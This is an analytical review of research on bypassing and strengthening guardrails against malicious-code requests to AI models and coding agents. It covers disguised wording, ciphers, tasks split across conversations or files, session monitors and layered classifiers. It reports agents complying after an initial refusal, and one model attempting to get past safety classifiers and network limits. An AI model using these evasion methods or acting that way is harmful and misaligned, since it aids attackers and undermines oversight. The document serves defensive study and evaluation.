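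MalwareBench may contain even stronger evidence of a separate filter. It tested two versions of GPT-4o with the same date, one of them labelled "nosafe". They refused similar shares of requests disguised with harmless wording (34% and 29%), but with one of the other disguises, the ordinary version refused 99% and the "nosafe" version 44%. A filter that recognised that disguise and was turned off in the "nosafe" version would explain the gap. The paper doesn't explain the label, so this is only a guess.

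Chen and colleagues ran the open models in *RMCBench* on their own server and don't mention any filter around them, so these models' refusal rates presumably measure trained refusal alone. They reached the two ChatGPT models through OpenAI's interface, so those rates may also reflect other guardrails.

To measure the layers separately, a tester has to be able to switch them off or read their logs. OpenAI can do this for its own products, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra reports jailbreak results for the main model alone. Outside researchers can put a filter of their choice around an open model and record what each part does. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks on the full sequence of input filter, model and output filter. Nearly every technique they tried could be detected by at least one filter, and they conclude that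 tests of models alone may have overestimated how well such attacks work in practice.

That conclusion applies most clearly to open models tested without filters. It is less relevant to CySecBench, because the commercial systems it tested may already have had filters running. The "at least one filter" standard is also generous, since a provider uses one or two particular filters rather than every filter in the study. Xin and colleagues also found that filters could better balance catching attacks with letting other requests through.

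### A comparison from 2026

The three studies can't provide a bypass rate for a current product. The more recent tests closest to them in design cover other harms as well as malicious code. The seven-model study by Niloy and Rahaman, for instance, covers several kinds of harm and tests only small open models.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested the same prompts with and without a disguise in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which avoids the main weakness of *RMCBench* and CySecBench. They used 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and reported results for eleven single-message jailbreak techniques on eight open-weight systems. Disguising the prompts raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. None of the eleven categories is specifically about malicious code, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the others. They also don't cover commercial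 systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The increase of 7.57 points happens to be almost the same as the average drop in refusals on the 12 MalwareBench models. In this study too, the systems differed widely. For the three smaller ones, with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 points. If 7.57 is a simple average over the eight systems, the share for the five larger ones must have stayed about the same on average. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised prompts than to the plain ones. Because there were so few systems, Maple and colleagues treat the link with size as preliminary.

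They offer several explanations for the three systems that did better under attack. The systems may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised prompts. The judges could also be partly responsible, as they tended to label safe answers as unsafe. A system may also refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of the request inside. Testing matching legitimate requests in the same disguise would help to reveal this.

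## Requests spread over conversations and coding agents

The rates so far come from single messages, but people who write software with a model usually send it many. A filter that classifies each message separately can miss a harmful request spread over a long exchange, even if it classifies every message correctly.

### What a filter loses when it checks one message at a time

Suppose a choir secretary wants a program that emails each singer a reminder before rehearsals, and asks a model for it in three parts. One part reads names and addresses from a spreadsheet, one puts a name into a letter, and one sends a list of emails with a short pause between them. Each part could belong to many other programs, so only someone who sees all three requests can tell that they form a mailing program.

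Suppose a provider wants to find mailing programs, and 5% of conversations include the first request, 4% the second and 3% the third. If the requests occurred independently, about 1,150 of every 10,000 conversations would include at least one of them, but fewer than one in 10,000 would include all three by chance. A filter that reads whole conversations could therefore identify the mailing programs with few false positives. A filter that checks single messages would have to flag hundreds of unrelated conversations or let the mailing programs through.

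The parts of a malicious task often keep some trace of its goal. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how well the safeguard model Llama Guard could separate parts of prohibited questions from parts of permitted ones. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Guessing gives 0.5. After training on a fifth of the test material, it scored 0.76 and 0.89 respectively, still well short of reliable. The questions were mainly about biosecurity, so the figures for code could be different.

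### Malicious tasks split over a conversation

For code, the main evidence comes from 2025. In *MOCHA*, Wahed, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often 20 models refused malicious coding requests made in one message or over several. They had a language model write plain requests for 13 types of malware, then rewrite them as single-message jailbreaks and as conversations of up to five messages that start innocently and become more suspicious. The conversations were scripted in advance, so the later messages don't react to the tested model's replies.

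The seven closed models refused between 13.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 54.5% (Amazon Nova Pro) of the test requests, and the 13 open ones between 2.5% (StableCode-3B) and 49.0% (Qwen2.5-Coder-14B). All the models date from early 2025 or before. The overall rates obscure much of the drop in refusals from single messages to conversations, since only 142 of the 400 test items are conversations. Wahed and colleagues give separate results for 19 of the models. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which refused 68.2% of single messages but only 14.1% of conversations.

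That comparison is not quite fair, because the single messages include both plain requests and jailbreaks. The table shows the two separately. The averages are calculated from the published rates.

| Request | Average refusal rate, 19 models | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one message | 56.7% | 87.9% | 84.6% |
| Disguised, one message | 23.2% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| Disguised, over a conversation | 6.3% | 14.1% | 4.2% |

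On average, disguising a request within one message lowered the refusal rate by about 34 points, and spreading it over a conversation lowered the rate by another 17. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the conversation accounts for 43 points rather than 54. These differences are approximate because the rows contain different requests.

The last row also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because Wahed and colleagues added a jailbreak technique to each message of a conversation. In the example they print, the later messages look suspicious even on their own. So the results are probably better evidence that models keep helping after the goal has become fairly clear than that splitting makes the goal undetectable. A filter on single messages might have stopped some of these conversations near the end.

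The judge counted any conversation that contained code and no recognised refusal as a bypass, and nobody ran the code. A model that wrote a harmless version of the program would therefore have failed.

### Training models to refuse split tasks

Wahed and colleagues then trained nine of the open models on about 10,000 of their malicious prompts, mixed with 10,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve the models' coding ability. The average refusal rate on the researchers' own test rose from 22% to 48%. Adding a safety instruction to the original models, without this training, raised the rate by only about four percentage points.

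Much of that improvement was on single messages. Training raised the share of the conversations refused from 14% to 63% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but only from 5% to 18% for the 7-billion-parameter version. A provider that relied on this training for a small model would still miss most split tasks.

According to the abstract, the training also raised refusals on outside tests by "up to 32.4%". The results section gives this figure as the average gain, in percentage points, on one outside set, but the nine models' gains on that set average 25.2 points, and the largest is 62.2. Over all four outside sets the average gain is about 15 points, partly because most of the models already refused every AdvBench prompt. All four sets consist of single messages, so they don't show whether the training helps with new kinds of conversation. In a separate, more relevant test on general multi-message jailbreaks,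 the refusal rate rose from 52.5% to 77.5% for the larger Qwen model and from 46.5% to 55.0% for the smaller one.

The models kept most of their coding ability after training. On two standard programming tests, eight of the nine models scored lower than before, by at most 3.9 points, and one scored 3.3 points higher. But these tests contain ordinary exercises, so they don't measure whether the trained models also began to refuse honest security work, where the training would most likely do damage.

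### Coding agents in three workspaces

An agent can receive part of a malicious program in its workspace (the files it works on) instead of in a message. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with JAWS-Bench, which gives agents 182 written requests in an empty workspace, 100 single malicious files, each with a gap to fill, and 180 multi-file malicious projects, each missing one function.

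The judge works in four stages. A language model decides whether the agent complied and then whether the result is harmful. If it is, automatic tools check the code for syntax errors, and another agent tries to run it in an isolated container. Each row below gives the share of all tasks that passed that stage and every earlier one. The averages cover seven models for the empty workspace and six for the other two settings.

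| Stage | Empty workspace | One file | Several files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent complied | 60.5% | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| The result was harmful | 57.8% | 71.2% | 74.1% |
| The code had no syntax errors | 52.3% | 26.0% | 59.9% |
| The code ran without errors | 27.2% | 4.3% | 31.3% |

Saha and colleagues give headline figures of 61%, 71% and 75% for the three settings, but the 61%, for the empty workspace, is the share of tasks on which the agent complied. The bypass rate in that setting is 58%, or 54% for the six models with results in all three settings.

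The low figure for working code in the one-file setting isn't reassuring. In about half of those runs, the agent failed at least once to replace the marked gap in the file, which is an editing problem. Agents that edit files more reliably would presumably produce more working code with the same guardrail.

The bypass rate rose on average across the settings, but individual models moved in opposite directions. GPT-4.1's rate went from 32% in the empty workspace to 91% with several files, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 70% to 45%, which Saha and colleagues attribute to trouble with the editing rather than to better refusals. The models that refused most in the empty workspace had the largest increases in bypass rate when there was already code to work on. This fits the earlier *RMCBench* finding that models seldom refuse to complete malicious code, although the tasks in the three settings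 differ.

A bypass also gives the user less in the second and third settings, because the tester supplied nearly all of the malicious program. The judge reads the whole workspace, so it could rate a result harmful even if the function the agent wrote was ordinary. The high rates therefore show that the guardrail failed to block requests despite the malicious code around them, but they don't measure how much harm the agent added.

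### What changes when a model runs as an agent

Saha and colleagues also sent the openly worded requests from the empty-workspace setting to the same models without an agent. On average, the bypass rates with agents were 1.6 times as high as those without.

| Model | Without an agent | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 15% |
| o1 | 10% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 26% |
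| Mistral Large | 32% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 73% |

The 1.6 figure is the average of seven ratios, so a small increase from a low rate can raise it considerably. The average bypass rate rose from 31% to 45%, or 1.4 times. GPT-4.1's rate fell, partly because the model often asked for clarification and the automated test had nobody to answer.

In the logs, some models refused at first, but the agent software automatically told them to continue. They then planned the task again, recast it as a demonstration, and wrote the program. The automatic instruction to continue seems to have caused this, and a developer could fix it. A chat product would normally have stopped at the refusal. An agent should stop there too, or at least apply the refusal to later steps unless the task has really changed.

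Saha and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, an instruction to check both the request and the workspace for possible harm before starting. In the several-file setting, this lowered compliance by 19 to 43 points for four of five models but had almost no effect on Qwen3-235B. They didn't try it on legitimate projects, so its effect on false refusals is unknown.

*Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026), an Alan Turing Institute study, found a wider gap in GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. Four models gave harmful answers to 8 of 816 direct requests, but to all 816 within a longer workflow. The study tested only this product, and just 78 of its 204 prompts came from a coding benchmark, so the result is better evidence about how poorly chat refusals can carry over to agents than about malware in particular.

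### What a session monitor must read

To catch a task split across requests, a monitor needs a record of more than the chat, because an agent writes its code straight to disk. Kumar and Maple recommend inspecting the scripts and data an agent writes. The monitor also needs access to the surrounding project, since the latest change, like the latest message, may show only part of the task.

Commands can show how someone is using a program. Code that sends reminders to a choir of forty could message four hundred thousand strangers without any changes, but the command that starts it may include the list of addresses. Saha and colleagues suggest that agents should need specific permission to run code, with a check beforehand. That is a good time for a careful check because the program has been written but hasn't yet run.

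The monitor also has to follow the goal as it develops. Wahed and colleagues tried the simplest version, a classifier that reads all the user's messages so far at each turn. It raised the refusal rates of two Qwen models by 10 to 18 points, depending on the model and test set, without changing their scores on ordinary programming tests. But because the classifier reads only the user's messages, it would miss anything the agent finds in a file or decides to do itself.

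*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor set-ups on artificial agent sessions. It records whether and when each monitor flagged a session, and counts a flag as timely if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the goal. The table gives results for split tasks, with the open model Gemma 4 as the monitor and each set-up allowed to flag at most 10% of honest sessions.

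| What the monitor reads and judges | Flagged at any point | Timely flag | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | One per agent message |
| The session so far, for the intent of all the tasks together | 96% | 17% | One per message |
| The session so far, for the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | One per agent message |
| Quotations that one call selects from the session and another scores | 93% | 50% | Two per agent message |

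Surprisingly, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message flagged 78% of the split tasks. A user may ask for only one harmless part of a task, but the agent often describes what it is about to do and includes the command in its message. So a provider that can check only one message at a time should probably check the agent's. The rate may be lower for real agents, because Gemma also wrote the sessions and usually explained its reasoning before acting.

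A monitor that judged the agent's actions separated harmful sessions from honest ones about as well as one that judged the tasks' intent (an AUC of 0.95 against 0.96), and it was much better at detecting prompt injection (0.99 against 0.52). An agent that handles both users' requests and outside documents therefore may not need a separate monitor for each.

Most of the mistimed flags on split tasks came too early. The monitors often reacted to preparatory steps, and Pramod and colleagues, who inspected 21 early flags, found one in a session where nothing harmful had happened at all. An early flag can still prevent harm, but the provider would be interrupting someone on weak evidence. The monitors flagged few honest sessions, so the early flags weren't random. Either the preparation looked different from honest work, or the artificial sessions contain clues that real ones wouldn't.

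### What monitoring costs

Rereading the whole session at every message quickly adds up to a lot of computation. In a session of 100 messages with 500 tokens each, reading every message once takes 50,000 tokens. Rereading everything so far at each message takes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 2.5 million tokens, which is about 50 times as many. Providers can reduce the computation by reusing some of it for the part that hasn't changed, or by having the monitor read a running summary, though a summary may leave out the innocent-looking part that matters later.

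Showing a monitor more text doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues tried the version that selects quotations because a study they cite found that monitors often did better when shown less. They also cite a study of an agent that spread a hidden task over many code changes. Giving the monitor more history failed, and only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught the agent.

If someone spreads the parts of a request over separate sessions, the provider has to keep a record for each user to detect this. Brown and colleagues tested a system that stores the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history and passes them together to a model whenever a new prompt arrives. With Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With Llama Guard, a smaller trained model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The system needs one extra model call per prompt, which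 adds fairly little computation.

Its weak point is probably its use of a single-prompt detector to pick the 30 prompts it stores, because such detectors are poor at recognising the parts of a split task. Large amounts of harmless traffic also considerably raised the false-alarm rate of every classifier that Brown and colleagues tried.

The record also reduces privacy, because it ties everything a person asks to one identity, including requests made months apart for unrelated reasons. A store of someone's most suspicious prompts will also give a misleading picture of an honest malware analyst. With coding agents, the monitor may read a company's unpublished source code and any passwords left in its files. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Running the monitor on the customer's own computers would keep the code private, but a malicious customer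 could then switch it off.

False alarms may be the hardest drawback to accept. A 10% limit allows 1,000 interruptions or reviews for every 10,000 honest sessions. The timely rates in the table are also somewhat too high, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same sessions they used for the results. Setting the thresholds on separate sessions lowered Gemma's timely rates for split tasks by about 12 points on average.

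With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because nothing harmful happened, which is right for a system that blocks sessions. But the user did ask for something harmful, and a provider might reasonably want to know if the same account keeps trying. A flag should pause a command that is about to run, but if the agent has already refused the request, the flag could go into the account's record.

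## Designing filters that recognise disguised requests

A designer can catch a request in altered text either by restoring the text to a plain form before checking it or by training the filter to understand the altered form.

### Normalising the text

Normalisation converts text to a standard form. Suppose a choir secretary asks for a mailing program in a message with invisible characters between some letters, look-alike letters from another alphabet, and a paragraph in Welsh. A normaliser removes the invisible characters, replaces the look-alikes with ordinary letters and has a model translate the Welsh. It should repeat these steps until the text stops changing, because decoding one passage may reveal another that needs translating. It also needs a limit on the number of rounds, or someone could make it run indefinitely.

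The filter should check a normalised copy of the prompt while the main model works from the original. An unusual character in a program may be there for a reason, and replacing it could break legitimate code.

Replacing characters takes almost no computation, but decoding and translation usually require a model call, and the model may refuse to handle harmful text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to convert disguised answers into plain English before another model graded them for harm. In a later public test, Anthropic's automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. About 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had run again. A live filter would have the same gap if it passed text that its decoder refused to read, so requests that fail decoding should go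 to a stronger check.

Normalisation does not expose a request disguised by harmless wording, because the text is already in its normal form. In MalwareBench, models refused requests disguised this way far less often than requests written in either cipher, so a provider that only normalises prompts would fix the smaller of the two problems.

### Training the filter on meaning

A classifier can learn to recognise a request in many forms if its training examples include those forms. To build its Constitutional Classifiers, for example, Anthropic first writes a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the filter should block and allow. The version for chemical weapons restricts help with acquiring certain chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would be more likely to block the whole subject.

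A language model that hasn't learned to refuse writes requests for every category, harmful and harmless, along with answers to them. Software translates these examples, rewords them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. Since the meaning stays the same, each copy keeps its original label. Another model invents new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages. The developers add harmless material collected from contractors and train the classifier on the whole set.

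A filter for code could use the same method. To detect requests for mailing programs, a provider should include some examples that never mention email and only describe reading rows from a table, filling in a template and sending the result to each address. The harmless examples would include requests for programs that read the rows and fill in the template but send nothing.

Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers caught more attacks when they were larger, had more training data, or had that data rewritten in more ways. Larger classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. But training can make up for some of the difference, since the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped more attacks than the larger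 Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only instructions and examples, and used less computing.

### Checking the answer as the model writes it

An output filter can recognise a harmful function even if the prompt described it innocently or placed it in a false professional setting. The original Constitutional Classifiers included a filter that estimated, after each token, the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

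To train the system, the developers gave every partial answer the label of the complete one. At first they scored the estimate at each token separately. They gradually switched to scoring the highest estimate so far, because in use a single high estimate permanently ends the answer.

Stopping the model partway works well for instructions whose harmful details come late. It is less reliable for code, because a program may contain a working harmful function long before its last line. A provider could hold back each file until the model has finished it, though users would wait longer.

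The mechanism that stops the answer also needs testing. In Anthropic's first trial, a mistake in the surrounding software caused one report to look like a universal jailbreak. The software delivered up to 128 tokens, which could be ten or more lines of code, after the filter had flagged the answer.

Dual-use code is hard to filter even when the filter analyses it accurately. Anthropic wants its Claude Fable 5 model to help find most vulnerabilities, but not the very complex ones that other widely available models can't find. Whether to block an answer therefore depends on what other models can currently do, which can't be determined from the answer. Partial code is similarly hard to filter, because the missing function of a malicious program may look ordinary on its own.

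An output filter may also have to deal with a main model that tries to get past it. In a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught the model trying to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. The model did this to complete the user's task.

### How the first Constitutional Classifiers performed

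Anthropic tested a prototype with red teaming, in which people try to break a system with its developer's permission. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that together they spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

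None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so this result is little evidence of how well a commercially viable filter would work.

The most successful testers reworded the questions until they sounded innocent or got very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues argue that both methods mainly exploited the grader. They may be right, since rewording a question can remove the detail that made it dangerous, as with the harmless wording in MalwareBench.

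A second version had more examples of permitted requests and smaller classifiers, and covered only chemical weapons. On an automated test, it cut the bypass rate from 86% to 4.4%. The attacks included types that the developers had kept out of the training data. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, a difference of about 19 conversations that could be due to chance. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

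The false refusal rate depended on the subject matter. It was about 1.74% when Anthropic used the improved method with the broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the chemical-weapons rules, the increase in false refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

In February 2025, Anthropic then let the public attack a system that covered chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their methods included ciphers aimed at the output filter, role play and harmless substitutes for incriminating words. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants got immediate feedback from the grader and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.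 Still, a system that holds for five days can fail on the sixth, so it needs someone who can update it quickly.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic replaced its two separate filters with an exchange classifier partly because testers had elicited answers whose meaning was clear only when read with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also describes attacks that scatter a request through harmless material, such as a codebase, and have the model reassemble it. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

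An exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches alongside the prompt. The researchers gave both sides of the conversation to the classifier they had already trained on prompts, which needed no special training for this. Scattered requests became easier to detect once the model started to reassemble them in its answer. This setup used 50% more compute than two separate filters because a larger classifier read the answers.

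To reduce computation, the new system first checks every exchange with a classifier that needs less compute, then sends about 10% of exchanges to a more accurate one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads only to another check. The new system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone, although newer models and more efficient software accounted for much of the reduction. The first stage used about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to read every exchange.

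The latest version in the paper replaces that first stage with a probe on the main model's activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

A single token can produce a misleading spike, so the training averages the probe's score over 16 tokens. It also gives the most weight to the points where the score is highest, so that the probe doesn't learn to flag the harmless opening of an answer that turns harmful later. The same precaution would help with code, since harmful and harmless programs often begin with the same routine lines.

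When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to the classifier.

The table compares the four systems. A "serious bypass" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

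| System | Relative computing cost | Serious bypasses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost is the best-supported result. Anthropic puts the cost of the last system at about 1% of that of running Claude Opus 4.

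The evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks from the rates, because the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no harder to break than the two separate ones, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to it about one time in four. For the same comparison between the last system and the first, the probability is about one in seven. These calculations assume that the attempts were independent, but they weren't, because testers worked on the same idea for hours. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way.

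The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. They hadn't found one for the two-classifier system either, but outside experts using automated tools did, with substantial effort. A bug bounty therefore gives only a lower limit on what a determined attacker can do.

Anthropic's public summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries and calls it an 87% drop from the original system. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase in refusals reported in the 2025 paper. In the newer paper's comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The 0.05% is also a share of all traffic, which presumably included a few real attacks.

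### From chemical weapons to cyber misuse

All results so far for Constitutional Classifiers concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are good evidence that a classifier can learn to recognise disguised requests, but they don't give a bypass rate for malicious code.

Cyber misuse is probably harder to filter than chemical weapons misuse. Few users of a general chatbot ask about anything close to chemical weapons, but programmers routinely ask about networks, passwords and file encryption. The false refusal rate rose even on chemistry questions, so a rate measured on general traffic would be far too low for a coding assistant.

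Anthropic uses classifiers to detect cyber misuse on its current models. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, reports that the filter on Claude Opus 5 also has a probe that passes suspicious conversations to a classifier. According to the same account, Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs, the form that computers run directly. The filter can apply this rule by checking the files, without judging the user's purpose. Developers normally have the source code of their own software, while an outsider often has only the compiled program. But a malware analyst usually has only the compiled program too, and would need verified access.

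thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the default cyber safeguards on that model would resemble those on Fable 5. For Fable 5 itself, Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, mentions an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours that found no universal jailbreak. This is a second-hand summary, and even if it is accurate, a narrower jailbreak could still produce one dangerous program.

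According to the most recent report, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks doesn't show this, because a filter that misses more attacks also blocks fewer requests. Confirming it would require testing both versions on the same malicious requests.

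When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so honest users still get help when the filter misjudges their requests. Malicious requests also go to this less capable model, so protection depends on what Opus 4.8 refuses and how much damage it could help with. Testers should judge the final response the user receives rather than count every switch to the older model as a refusal.

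OpenAI's filter for GPT-6 Astra, described in the first section, also has two stages, but its first stage only identifies the subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* contrasts this with Anthropic's first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts directly. A false professional setting, such as a supposed penetration test, shouldn't get a request past a subject filter, because the request is still about cybersecurity. A request worded harmlessly, describing a program only as loops and file operations, might get past it.

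Anthropic has also proposed a draft scale for ranking cyber jailbreaks by severity. It is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. In one example, a model reveals a famous vulnerability from 2021. This would have been serious before anyone knew about the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. Both cases would count equally towards a bypass rate, so designers also need something like this scale to decide which weaknesses to fix first.

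None of these filters solves the problem of a task split over many requests, which requires the session monitoring described in the previous section. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic now offers such monitoring to businesses whose conversations stay in their own cloud.

### Training the model to consider the purpose

Developers can also train the main model to reason about a request before answering. The model writes out what the finished program would do, who might want it, and how the developer's rules apply to it before deciding whether to help.

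Having the model restate a request in plain words before answering should work best on disguises that the model understands but doesn't connect with its refusal training. With code obfuscation, the harmfulness signal that Chua and colleagues measured returned only after the model had begun its answer, and then only partly. If the model restates the request first, the signal may return before the model starts to comply. Restating would also help when intent is spread over a prompt and several files, because the model has to put the parts together to describe the program.

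MalwareBench included two early reasoning models, which responded to the disguises in opposite ways. The figures are from Li and colleagues, except the last column, which is calculated from their scores and refusal rates.

| Model | Refused plain requests | Refused disguised requests | Average quality of other answers (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 70.3% | 77.3% | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 33.5% | 3.7 |
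| All 29 models | | 49.7% | 2.9 |

Both models gave unusually good answers when they didn't refuse, presumably because they could work out what a disguised request meant. Reasoning ability therefore seems to help the attacker as much as the guardrail unless the developer has trained the model to use it for judging requests. Two models are too few to establish this, and an outside filter may have produced some of o1-preview's refusals. A proper test would compare versions of one model that differ only in whether they learned to reason about a request's purpose.

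Reasoning can also lead the model to rationalise complying, as some agents did in the tests by Saha and colleagues. A model that looks for an innocent explanation will often find one, particularly for dual-use code. The extra text also adds time and computation to every request, including the vast majority that are harmless. A provider could reduce this overhead by asking for the longer reasoning only when a lightweight classifier flags the request.

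### What several layers add up to

In a hypothetical system, the input filter misses 40% of malicious requests, trained refusal misses 50% and the output filter misses 30%. If the misses are independent, the input filter lets through 400 of 1,000 malicious requests, the model answers 200 of those, and the output filter passes 60 of the answers. The bypass rate is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the other two layers also miss the 300 requests that the output filter misses, all 300 get through and the bypass rate is 30%. The rate can't be higher, because the output filter stops the other 700.

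Obfuscation raises the rate towards the upper end because one disguise can make several layers fail together. The next example keeps the same three average miss rates, but half the requests are plain and half are disguised.

| | 500 plain requests | 500 disguised requests | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter misses | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Trained refusal misses | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Output filter misses | 5% | 55% | 30% |
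| All three miss | 0.1% | 30.8% | 15.5% |

The layers' misses are independent within each group but correlated across all 1,000 requests, because a request that gets past one layer is probably disguised and will probably get past the next. The bypass rate is two and a half times the 6% calculated from the averages. An attacker who sends only disguised requests would succeed 31% of the time.

Filter layers in real systems may miss the same disguised requests. A developer may train them on the same synthetic examples or build them from related models, so a form of disguise missing from one layer's training is missing from all of them. Attackers also adapt their prompts to the whole system and keep the ones that get past every layer.

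A designer can reduce the overlap between layers by choosing ones that use different information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* offers some evidence for this. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, while using less compute. For code, a check that runs the program would add even more independent information, because it doesn't depend on how anyone described the task.

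In the 2025 tests, a model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of a sample of prompts from the bug bounty. Refusal training lowered that only to 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that had got past the other layers. Checking whether the two classifiers tend to miss the same attacks would also require the output classifier's miss rate on all the attacks that got past the model without classifiers.

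In a two-stage sequence like Anthropic's probe and classifier, the second stage reads only the exchanges that the first flags. The sequence therefore blocks an attack only if both stages catch it, unlike layers that can each block a request on their own. If the first stage misses 5% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the sequence catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and misses 14.5%, which is worse than either stage alone. In return, it saves computing and lowers the number of false refusals. The first stage's threshold has to be set so that it flags generously.

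A provider can measure how much the layers' misses overlap by sending the same requests through every layer and recording each decision, even after one layer has blocked the request. If the share of requests that all the layers miss is far above the product of their separate miss rates, another layer of the same kind will probably add little.

### Whether outside filters weaken trained refusal

Li and colleagues conjecture that outside filters led engineers to neglect the main model's own safety. Engineers plausibly had an incentive to do so. Refusal training can make a model less helpful, and in Anthropic's bounty sample it stopped far fewer attacks than the classifiers did. A company with limited time could reasonably devote more of that time to the filters.

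But the gap between CodeLlama-70B and the newer Llama-3.3-70B is thin evidence for this. Among the small models in the same study, the newer one refused more often, with Llama-3-8B refusing 53% of disguised requests and CodeLlama-7B refusing 48%. CodeLlama also inherited a large set of safety examples from Llama 2, which may explain the larger model's refusals even if the engineers' attention did not change.

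A more recent comparison also counts against a general decline. In 2026, Anthropic tested cyber requests in Claude Code, its coding agent. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. The company was already using outside classifiers, which evidently didn't stop it from improving refusals. This is one company's account of two models, and other developers may have chosen differently.

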